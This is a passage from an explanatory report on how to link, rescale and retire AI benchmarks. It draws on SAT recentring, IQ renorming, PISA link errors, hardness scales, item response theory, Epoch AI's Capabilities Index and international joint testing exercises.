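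Many people still assumed that 500 was average. Education Week (1994) gives the example of a student who scored 450 on both parts. The student was above average in verbal skills and below average in mathematics, but might think both needed equal work. The College Board decided to move both averages back to about 500, using students who had finished school in 1990 as the new reference group. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) describes the data, which came from 35 editions of the test taken between October 1988 and June 1990.

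The new scale came into use for the SAT in April 1995, with tables for converting old scores. The College Board could score the same answer sheet on either scale, so no student had to take two tests to produce the tables. Kitchen table math's *SAT equivalent scores* (2011) lists an old verbal score of 640 as 700 on the new scale, and an old mathematics score of 710 as 700. The size of the adjustment therefore depended on the section and the score. Verbal scores rose by about 75 points near the average and by 60 at 640, and some high mathematics scores fell.

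Recentring also made the test worse at separating the best students. All old verbal scores from 730 to 800 became 800, so eight different results turned into one, and nobody can convert a new 800 back to the old score. An opinion piece in a student newspaper, The Dartmouth's *SAT recentering defines down success* (1995), correctly complained that fewer scores were left for above-average students. The number of possible verbal scores above the average fell from 38 to 30 when the average moved from about 425 to 500. The College Board had made scores easier for most people to interpret, but had brought the test closer to saturation at the top.

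The education historian Diane Ravitch objected that two averages of 500 would hide how far verbal scores had lagged behind mathematics (Education Week, 1996). She had a point, since few people who read a headline look up a conversion table. But the old gap showed only that verbal scores had fallen further relative to the original reference group, which was small and unusually privileged, not that students were worse at reading than at mathematics. That comparison can still be made using the conversion tables.

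A conversion table can't show whether the test still measures the same skills. A year before it recentred SAT scores, the College Board dropped antonym questions and began to allow calculators. Anyone comparing students from 1985 and 2000 has to account for these changes as well as the new scale, but the table only covers the scale.

### Keeping the average IQ at 100

Publishers of intelligence tests reset the scale with each new edition, a process called norming. They give the test to a sample chosen to represent the population, then set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 115 still means a result one standard deviation above the average, but the performance it requires has changed.

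In 1984 the psychologist James Flynn examined studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They usually scored higher on the older one, because its norms came from a population that did worse. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. The average American of 1932 would have scored 86 by the norms of 1978.

Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. They may have become better at the kinds of abstract puzzles in the tests, partly through longer schooling. To track such changes, researchers need to keep the same people's results on two editions of a test, because published IQs always average about 100.

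Resetting the average matters most to people near a threshold. An IQ of about 70 or below is one of the usual criteria for diagnosing intellectual disability. If average scores rise by 0.3 points a year, somebody who scores 73 on a test with 20-year-old norms would score about 67 on a new one. In 2003 Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci found that American pupils near the threshold lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them with a newly normed edition. These pupils were also more likely to receive the diagnosis than pupils who took the old edition again. If a rule specifies a score but not the edition of the test, a new edition can therefore change who meets the rule even though its wording stays the same.

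A scale of this kind would be easy to make for AI. Testers could set the average score of the current leading models to 100 every year. They could still use the scale to rank models, but it would not show progress unless testers also ran some older models each time.

### PISA publishes an error for its links

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries roughly every three years. Each round repeats some tasks from earlier rounds and adds new ones. OECD guidance on trends requires that rounds share enough tasks and that these tasks keep their measurement properties over time.

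In practice tasks don't keep their properties exactly. Pupils may get better at reading graphs and worse at reading long texts, so the measured trend depends partly on which tasks the OECD happens to repeat. PISA therefore publishes a link error, which is an estimate of how uncertain the connection between two rounds is. It comes on top of the sampling error, which arises because only some pupils take the test, as Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, explain. The uncertainty of a change between two rounds is

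√(s₁² + s₂² + l²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the sampling errors in the two rounds and l is the link error.

The OECD put the link error in reading at 5.3 points between 2012 and 2015, but only 1.5 between 2018 and 2022. In 2015 most countries switched from paper to computers. The OECD also changed its statistical model and stopped counting questions that pupils hadn't reached as wrong answers. For a country with a sampling error of 2.5 points in each round, the total uncertainty is 6.3 points for the earlier comparison and 3.8 for the later one. Its score had to change by about 12 points in the earlier period, and 7.5 in the later one, for it to be reasonably sure the difference was real. Pupils of the age PISA tests gain about 20 points in a school year, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

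Testing more pupils reduces the sampling error but not the link error, which affects every country in the same way. Between 2022 and 2025 the average science score in 35 OECD countries fell by 3 points, which the OECD doesn't consider statistically significant. The sampling error of an average over that many countries is well below one point, so most of the uncertainty must come from the link error. Reading fell by 14 points and mathematics by 9, which are both too large to be due to link error.

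The order of the tasks also affects scores. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that pupils tested on reading in the second hour scored on average over 10 points lower than those tested in the first, a difference of half a year's learning. This hardly affects the trend, because PISA assigns the order at random and the difference hasn't widened over time. A condition that shifts scores does little harm to the trend as long as testers keep it the same from round to round.

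When the OECD revised its definition of mathematical skill for 2022, the repeated tasks still reflected the old one. A country's result could change because its pupils had improved or because the new emphasis suited them better, and the link error can't separate the two.

PISA 2025 may also contain a change that has no adequate link. The OECD carefully linked the tests, but its conclusion about the gap between rich and poor pupils also depended on a questionnaire. It reported that the gap had narrowed, mainly because advantaged pupils did worse. Their reading scores fell by 20 points, against 4 for disadvantaged pupils. *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong* (Pedro, 2026) describes a working paper by Marc Colomer and colleagues that attributes much of this to the index the OECD uses to decide who is advantaged. The index has three parts, and one of them, possessions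 in the home, changed considerably between 2022 and 2025. If the new index puts more pupils in the wrong group, the measured gap narrows even if no pupil does any worse.

### Hardness is whatever the procedure measures

Engineers have no constant of nature for the hardness of a metal, and no stored piece of metal defines it either. They define it by a procedure. In the Rockwell C test, used for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, increases the force to about 1,471 newtons and then returns to the small one. It measures how much deeper the cone now sits, and the hardness is

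100 − h / 0.002,

where h is the extra depth in millimetres. A steel with an extra depth of 0.08 mm has a hardness of 60, which is typical of a good knife.

The procedure has to be exact because a different cone would give different numbers, and nobody could say which set was the true hardness. The standard specifies a cone with an angle of 120 degrees and a rounded tip with a radius of 0.2 mm, and it limits how long the machine applies each force. Scratching the metal or bouncing a weight off it would measure something else. The scale is still useful because different factories get nearly the same number for the same steel, and the number helps predict how well a tool will wear.

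Rockwell C also has a limited range. In soft metals the diamond sinks too far, so engineers use other Rockwell scales, with a ball and a smaller force. They convert one scale to another with published tables, which are separate for steel, nickel alloys, brass and other groups of metals. Two metals that give the same result in one test can give different results in another, because metals differ in how much they harden as they deform. A conversion worked out for steel can therefore be wrong for brass even if every measurement was perfect.

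AI testers could fairly easily specify their procedures as exactly as the Rockwell hardness test does. Converting scores between benchmarks is harder, because a conversion that works for one generation of models may not work for the next, just as a hardness conversion for steel does not work for brass.

### What a good replacement depends on

These fields keep results comparable across a replacement, within an error they can estimate. The error is a few per cent for factor VIII and a few points for PISA, which is far larger than in timekeeping, but doctors and education ministries can usually work with it. However, the units and scores do not keep a fixed meaning over long periods. A factor VIII unit today may differ noticeably from one in 1971, and an IQ of 100 refers to a different population each time publishers renorm the test.

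Replacement also has to begin while the old standard is still usable. WHO has to compare a new preparation with the old one, so it starts work on a replacement when stock runs low. AI testers can copy a benchmark without limit, but contamination or saturation can still spoil it, much as an ampoule can lose its potency.

The condition that AI meets least well is that test-takers' abilities stay similar from one round to the next. The 14-point fall in reading that alarmed governments is small compared with the gap in science between the strongest and weakest tenths of pupils, which is more than 250 points. The scores of pupils in 2022 and 2025 therefore overlap almost completely, and the same tasks suit both groups. If pupils' scores rose as fast as those of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, few tasks would be neither too hard for one round nor too easy for the next, and the OECD's link error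 would be much larger.

The College Board also had the advantage of owning the test and holding the answer sheets, so it could rescore old results whenever it liked. WHO depends on many laboratories, but they accept its committee's decision on the final value. In AI, the old benchmark, its replacement and the models often belong to different organisations, and a company can withdraw a model before anyone has run it on the new test.

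## Can scores on an old benchmark be carried over to a new one?

Linking two tests means estimating how their scales relate, so that people can express a result on one as a result on the other. For AI benchmarks, the obvious first step is to run the same systems on both. Neither a fixed difference nor a fixed ratio can reliably convert the scores, because percentages stop at 0 and 100. Suppose a system gets 88 per cent on an old benchmark and 27 per cent on its replacement. Subtracting 61 points from every old score would turn 50 per cent into −11 per cent. Multiplying by 27/88 would turn a perfect old score into 31 per cent, but many systems with perfect old scores would do better than that on the new benchmark. Education researchers avoid this problem by placing both tests on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

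### Ability minus difficulty

Their method, item response theory, treats each answer as a chance event. The probability of success depends on how able the test-taker is and how hard the task is. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest formula in 1960:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where p is the probability of success, θ the ability and b the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three, and it never quite reaches 100.

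Turned round, the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The system in the example scores 88 per cent on the old test, which gives 2, and 27 per cent on the new test, which gives −1. It is therefore two units above the old test and one unit below the new one, so the new test is three units harder.

If Rasch's formula holds, any other system would give the same answer apart from chance errors. Take one old task and one new task, and count only the occasions when a system solves exactly one of them. The odds that it solved the old one are

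p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) = e^(b₂ − b₁),

where 1 stands for the old task and 2 for the new one. The ability has cancelled out. With difficulties of 0 and 3 the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, for weak and strong systems alike. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford, gives this independence from the test-taker as one reason why some researchers regard Rasch's formula as the only proper model of measurement. It is the closest thing in testing to a frequency ratio. The difference is that physicists have good reason to expect a constant ratio, while testers have to check whether their tasks and test-takers follow the formula at all.

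### Why the numbers on the scale are conventions

The prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty therefore leaves it unchanged, so testers can put the zero of the scale anywhere. They can also choose the size of the unit, because doubling all the numbers gives the same prediction as long as they halve the difference before putting it into the formula.

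The spacing is a choice too, which is less obvious. Write A for e^θ and B for e^b. Rasch's formula then becomes

p = A / (A + B),

which gives exactly the same predictions. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. Measured by θ, the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 0 to 1. Measured by A, it is more than seven times as big. No test result can show which is right, so a claim that one model was "twice the advance" of another depends on the scale. The order of the models does not.

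Psychologists have had this problem since the first intelligence tests. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) quotes Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who wrote that their scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and not a measurement like that of length. They used it as a measurement anyway, for practical reasons. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick defended the same practice in 1968, arguing that what matters is whether the resulting scale is useful. That defence is fair for a school test but weaker when people use the scale to argue about whether AI progress is speeding up, since the answer can depend on how the scale spaces the scores.

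### When two tests are interchangeable

Testing specialists keep the word "equating" for links so good that it makes no difference which test somebody took. Different editions of the same college admissions test come close. The usual conditions are strict:

- Both tests measure the same thing. Dorans and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, point out that this can be a complex mixture of skills, provided that the two tests share it.
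- Both are equally reliable, so a test of 50 tasks can't stand in for one of 500.
- The conversion works in both directions. Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
- No test-taker has a reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers.

The last condition is the easiest to check with data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed computing the conversion separately for each group, then taking the root mean square of the differences between the group conversions and the overall one. If the result is large, the tests aren't interchangeable, however carefully the overall conversion was calculated.

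Two weaker kinds of link, prediction and concordance, are still useful. A prediction estimates the score on one test from the score on another, but it can't be reversed. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for someone two standard deviations above average on the old test is 1.6 standard deviations above average on the new one. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. A concordance matches the scores that the same share of a group reaches on each test. American colleges use one to compare SAT and ACT scores. A concordance works in both directions, but it may not hold for a different group.

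A harder benchmark can't be equated with the saturated one it replaces, even if the tasks are of exactly the same kind, because the two aren't equally reliable for a given system. For example, testers can measure a system of ability 4 to about 0.34 units with 500 tasks of difficulty 0, and to 0.10 with 500 tasks of difficulty 3. They make the new benchmark to get this extra precision. They can still hope to put both tests on one scale and to know how uncertain the distance between them is.

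### Measuring the link before the old test saturates

The uncertainty depends heavily on which systems take both tests. Suppose each test has 500 tasks, all of difficulty 0 on the old test and 3 on the new one. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its log-odds is

1 / √(n p (1 − p)).

For a system of ability 2, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.138 on the old test and 0.101 on the new one. The link is the difference between the two log-odds, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 0.17. The table repeats the calculation for other abilities.

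| Ability of the system | Old test | New test | Standard error of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.92 |

The best system for linking the two tests would have an ability of 1.5, halfway between them, and would give a standard error of 0.16. A system of ability 4 gives a link twice as uncertain as one of ability 2, so it would take about four systems of ability 4 to match one of ability 2. The link is less certain because a system of ability 4 should miss only nine of the 500 old tasks, and a few misses more or less change its estimated ability noticeably. If it happens to miss six, the estimate rises to 4.4, and if it misses twelve, the estimate falls to 3.7. A system of ability 6 should miss about one old task and has nearly a 30 per cent chance of missing none, in which case its estimated log-odds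 would be infinite and the link impossible to calculate.

Mistakes in the old test distort the estimated link more than chance does. If ten of the 500 old tasks have wrong answer keys, so that no system can pass them, the score of the system of ability 2 drops from 88.1 to 86.3 per cent, and the estimated link falls from 3 to 2.84. The score of the system of ability 4 drops from 98.2 to 96.2 per cent, and the link falls to 2.24. This second error, 0.76, is more than twice the standard error, and running more systems of the same ability would not reduce it. Leaked answers raise the estimate instead. If the system of ability 2 has memorised 50 of the old tasks, the link comes out at 3.12, and the new test looks harder than it is.

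For these reasons, it is better to measure the overlap early, while good systems still fail a fair share of the old tasks. AI testers have an advantage over schools here, because a model with frozen weights can take both tests in full, as many times as the budget allows. Pupils get tired and learn from the test they have just taken, so schools often give different tests to different groups and link the tests through a shared set of tasks, one of several designs that Moses describes.

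The example simplifies reality by making all the tasks on each test equally hard. Benchmark designers can also vary the difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark measures precisely, but only in a narrow range. If their difficulties vary widely, it covers more models but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. A benchmark with varied difficulties also lasts longer and is easier to link to its successor.

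### One scale for dozens of benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links many benchmarks at once in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed with funding from DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both of the benchmarks involved, or because a longer chain of models and benchmarks connects them.

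The formula is Rasch's with one addition:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that differs from one benchmark to the next. Rasch's formula concerns single tasks, but Ho and colleagues apply theirs to a benchmark's average score, since for many benchmarks nobody has published the results task by task. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a small α, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve.

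A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The model has 253 numbers to estimate, and there are about five scores for each number. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 a year.

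They also tried to break the result in several ways.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fitting 100 random selections of the benchmarks | Progress of 0.43 to 0.64 a year in 95% of them |
| Using other benchmarks as the anchor | Small changes in the estimates |
| Predicting METR's time horizons | Explained 85% of the variation in their logarithm, against 62% for the median single benchmark |
| Comparing benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't | Capabilities 0.12 higher on the reported ones, which chance could explain |
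| Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% | An equally good fit |

The comparison with METR is the most useful of these because METR's tasks and method are different, though both measures lean towards software and reasoning. The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because it used only 19 benchmarks and could easily miss a real effect of 0.12, or two to three months of progress.

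The straight line fits as well as the S-shaped curve, but the two imply different distances on the scale. With the S-shaped curve, going from 88 to 95 per cent takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 73. With the straight line, the first gain takes less than a third as much as the second. We therefore can't tell from the scores which distance is right.

### The index since November 2026

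Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version that combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Its anchors are now two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's value is relative to those two. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI changed the statistics in early November 2026 to give better estimates of uncertainty. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and Epoch AI publishes the average with an interval that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

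Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with ARC-AGI and the programming benchmark WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, respectively.

| Capability of the model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is harder than the other benchmark for a model with an ability score of 140, but easier for one at 150. So even in Epoch AI's formula, which benchmark is harder can depend on the model being tested. Rasch's cancellation, which makes a link between benchmarks independent of ability, only works when their slopes are equal.

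Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. With the slopes above, a model at 174 should score 99.8 per cent on ARC-AGI and 91 per cent on WeirdML. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and neither of these would count toward the four. The rule is sensible, but it means that Epoch AI needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks on which the leading models score within that range.

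Perfect scores cause a further difficulty because the new statistics can't handle a score of exactly 100 per cent. Epoch AI changes it to 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this choice. It might, because the log-odds of 99.9 per cent are 6.9 and those of 99.99 per cent are 9.2. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference alone corresponds to roughly 11 points. The model's other scores would reduce the effect, but the test results give no basis for choosing one figure over the other.

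The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models score close to zero on them. As better models arrive, the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks will probably fall, and the values of models tested on them will change too. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly with new data, even if nobody has retested that model.

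Anthropic has run into the shortage of hard benchmarks with its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain, and few models and tests connected Anthropic's internal results with the public ones. Anthropic's models had been improving faster, but the estimated speed-up depended on when it began. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6. These are the figures people most want from such an index, and a single very capable model with few suitable tests can change them by a factor of two.

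### Can the index show that progress is speeding up?

Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a similar speedup on the original scale, where progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024.

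Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that any of this measures a change in speed. His main argument is that people design and choose benchmarks to tell current models apart. If new benchmarks come to cover a narrower range of ability than older ones, scores on them will rise faster even if models improve at the same pace. Epoch AI's slopes correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. If the shapes can differ, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. The agreement with METR's horizons doesn't settle the question either, because METR also chooses its tasks to suit current models.

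Lewis is right about the logic, but it is harder to say how much it matters in practice. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations still wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to be careful with a single break in the trend. But the later trend of 14 points a year rests on two years of models. It could be purely an effect of the scale only if the benchmarks had changed character at about the time reasoning models arrived. Loss on OpenAI's code, which involves no benchmark tasks, has also fallen faster since early 2026.

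Correlations with other measures don't help much with this question. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a separate measure built from different benchmarks, over 118 model versions. But Lewis calculates that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own ranking, in which neighbouring models are all the same distance apart. A correlation of 0.95 can therefore confirm the order of the models while providing almost no evidence about the distances between them. For many purposes the order is enough. When *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, replaced the index with two other scales, one of them based on users' votes, two of its main results kept the same direction.

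### Tests that are harder for some families than for others

Scores can be linked between benchmarks much more reliably if the same tests are hard for all models, and this is mostly the case. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number that Ho and colleagues assign to each model explains on average 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

The exceptions vary by developer and type of task. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images of places, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for programming and Google DeepMind trains its models more for images. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation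 in scores. The first measures general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", measures how much a model combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

An invented example shows how this affects a link. Suppose a Claude model scores 70 per cent on a programming test and 40 per cent on an image test, while a Gemini model scores 50 and 60. Based on the Claude model's scores, the image test is 1.25 units harder than the programming test, but based on the Gemini model's, it is 0.41 units easier. The average is 0.42, and each model is 0.83 away from it, which is also the root mean square difference that Dorans and Holland would have testers calculate. With 500 tasks on each test, the standard error of either model's link is only about 0.13, and adding tasks would reduce that error but not the difference between the links.

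A programming test and an image test are an extreme pair, since nobody would replace one with the other. A new programming benchmark should suit roughly the same models as the old one. But replacements often change more than the difficulty, as ARC-AGI did when it went from puzzles to games. The evidence here also comes from whole benchmarks. Two model families could have the same average on a test but fail different tasks, so removing or replacing some of the tasks could affect their scores differently.

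Testers can estimate the uncertainty in carrying scores over by running several models from each of three or four families on both benchmarks and measuring the spread between families. This estimate is much like the link error that PISA publishes. Epoch AI's intervals partly reflect the disagreement between families, since its formula treats it as noise in the scores. But unlike noise, a real difference between families doesn't average out as data accumulate.

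### Choosing tasks to suit the model

Item response theory also lets testers choose tasks to suit each model. In adaptive testing, a computer gives the model a task, updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next task close to that level. The information a task adds to the estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50 per cent and 0.018 when it is 98.2 per cent, so a task at the model's level adds about as much information as 14 of the easier ones.

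Using answers from 65 models to about 110,000 questions, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li et al., 2025) predicts a model's scores on 112 held-out tests from only 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error below 7 percentage points. The paper presents the method as an alternative to fixed benchmarks. Testers could retire easy tasks from a large pool and add harder ones without ever replacing the whole test.

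An error of 7 points is too large to separate leading models, though, and the method depends more on stable task difficulties than an ordinary benchmark does. If every model takes the same 500 tasks, their scores are comparable even if nobody knows how hard the tasks are, but if each model takes a different 16, the comparison depends entirely on difficulties that testers estimated from earlier models. A single leaked task, which would hardly matter among 500, could also matter when there are only 16.

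### The index and a second based on several atoms

Epoch AI's index looks much like the proposal to define the second by a weighted mean of several transitions. Both use several references, give more weight to those that carry more information, and need a joint fit to comparisons that many people made for different purposes.

Frequency, however, has a natural zero, where nothing oscillates, so metrologists need to choose only one number to fix the unit. Capability has no such zero, so Epoch AI has to choose two, the scores of its anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Errors therefore grow outside the anchors' range. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, further than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimated distance between the anchors were wrong by 10 per cent, Fable's score would be wrong by 2.4 points, or two months of progress at the recent rate.

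The weights and the number N define the proposed second regardless of later measurements. Epoch AI's scale fixes by definition only the values of its two anchors. All other values are fitted to the scores, so adding new scores can change a model's value even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The comparison fails most clearly on continuity. Metrologists can change the weights and keep every recommended frequency the same by adjusting N. Epoch AI can rescale its results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But if it adds ten programming benchmarks, models that are good at programming will rise and others will fall, and no rescaling can return them all to their old scores. Inconsistent ratios between clocks mean that somebody has made a mistake, but inconsistent results between AI models may only mean that Claude and Gemini are good at different things.

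## What would a retirement procedure modelled on the second require?

Metrologists have to meet the criteria that Dimarcq and colleagues list before a new transition can define the second. Most of these criteria have a counterpart for benchmarks, with tolerances of about a percentage point instead of parts in 10^18.

| Requirement for the second | Counterpart for a benchmark | Current practice in AI testing |
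|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Estimates of chance error, faulty tasks, grading mistakes and leaked answers | Careful testers state the chance error and seldom the rest |
| Agreement between institutes | Several testers run the same model with their own software and get the same score | Government institutes have tried it since 2024 |
| Correction for gravity | None | No formula converts a score from one set-up to another |
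| Link to caesium | The same models take the old test and the new one | Rare, and seldom planned |
| Regular calibrations of TAI | Testers publish scores on the new test for some months before it replaces the old one | Happens by accident |
| Room for improvement | The best models score well above zero and well below the highest attainable score | Common at first, but short-lived |
| Access for users | Public instructions and software, and some way to take the test | Conflicts with keeping tasks secret |

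Benchmark makers could adopt the error budget soonest. NIST has published a statistical method for chance error (AI 800-3) and applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The method also estimates how hard each task is. The other entries take more work. Experts have to read the tasks to find faulty ones, and people have to regrade a sample of answers if a program or an AI model does the scoring. Nobody has a reliable way to put an upper limit on the effect of leaked answers, so that entry would remain a rough guess.

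Benchmarks have no counterpart to the correction for gravity, because nobody can calculate how much a different harness or prompt will change a model's score. So testers have to agree on the conditions beforehand, or report how much the score varies between reasonable choices.

Access is harder to arrange for benchmarks than for clocks, because developers can train on any task that testers publish. NIST is trying a compromise with its AITE programme, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they never see. The programme's first three tasks cover only image analysis. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for publishing a test's purpose and methods but withholding details that would help attackers or contaminate later models.

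### When institutes ran the same tests

In the autumn of 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the model Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmark. They knew the benchmark was probably saturated, but this did no harm because they wanted to compare their own methods, much as laboratories compare clocks.

The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points. They shared their code and the model's answers to find out why (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their programs had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared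 with 96.4 for the American institute and 94.8 for the British one.

The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the American and British results is about twice the combined standard error. This probably understates its significance, because the standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, and both institutes used the same questions. The American and Singaporean institutes, which had used the same worked examples as well as the same questions, ended up 0.2 points apart, so the examples may explain the remaining gap between the American and British results.

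A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for it. Britain's prompt gave a score of 73.3, Singapore's gave 77.5, and America's, which included detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, gave 82.7. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 19 times the combined standard error, even though no institute made a mistake. Laboratories disagree in the same way when they measure factor VIII with different methods.

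The network's second exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. For its cybersecurity part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union first ran two models with common settings to check that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that most changes had little effect and that the choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Doubling the limit on a model's output from 2.5 to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered the success rate of one of the two models.

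On about half of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Repeating the tests reduced the uncertainty over the first five attempts, but ten attempts were hardly better than five.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* adds that the models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

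The other part of the exercise tested whether agents leak private information or help with fraud, and used two AI models as judges. One judge disagreed with human graders in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than people. If the better judge had been too lenient in every disagreement, it would have overstated the pass rate by about 23 percentage points, on tests that agents passed about 40 per cent of the time in English. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of how agents handle sensitive data.

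These exercises are the closest thing AI testing has to the agreement criterion for clocks, and they suggest a realistic tolerance. When a program can check the answers, institutes that have compared code can agree to within a point or two. Their scores can differ by almost ten points if they use different prompts, and the error could be larger still with an AI judge. A link between an old benchmark and a new one can't be much more accurate than this if different testers ran them.

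A third tester helps show where a disagreement comes from, as a third clock does. Rachel Godun of NPL told SciTechDaily that comparing ten clocks at once, with more than one kind of link, made it easier to find the source of a problem.

### A procedure for one saturated benchmark

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in a single announcement in February 2026. A planned retirement modelled on the second would have taken longer and gone roughly like this:

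1. When the makers publish the benchmark, they state the score at which they will begin to replace it, as a share of the highest attainable score.
2. When a model reaches that score, the makers and some outside testers choose a successor, and experts audit the old tasks for faults.
3. For several months, at least three testers run the same models on both tests with the same written settings. The models come from three or four developers, and some have public weights.
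4. The testers publish the link between the two scales with its error, including the spread between families of models, and release the results task by task.
5. The makers set a date after which nobody should use the old test to rank leading models.
6. The old test stays available for weaker models and for detecting regressions, meaning abilities that a new version of a model has lost.

The trigger has to leave enough time to build the successor. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, and with the slope Epoch AI estimates for ARC-AGI, the best ARC-AGI score would rise from 70 to 90 per cent in five and a half months, and from 50 to 90 per cent in nine. Zero Energy took five months to build, so a trigger at 70 per cent would barely leave enough time, and one at 50 per cent would be safer. Scores rise more slowly on WeirdML, where going from 70 to 90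 per cent would take more than 14 months.

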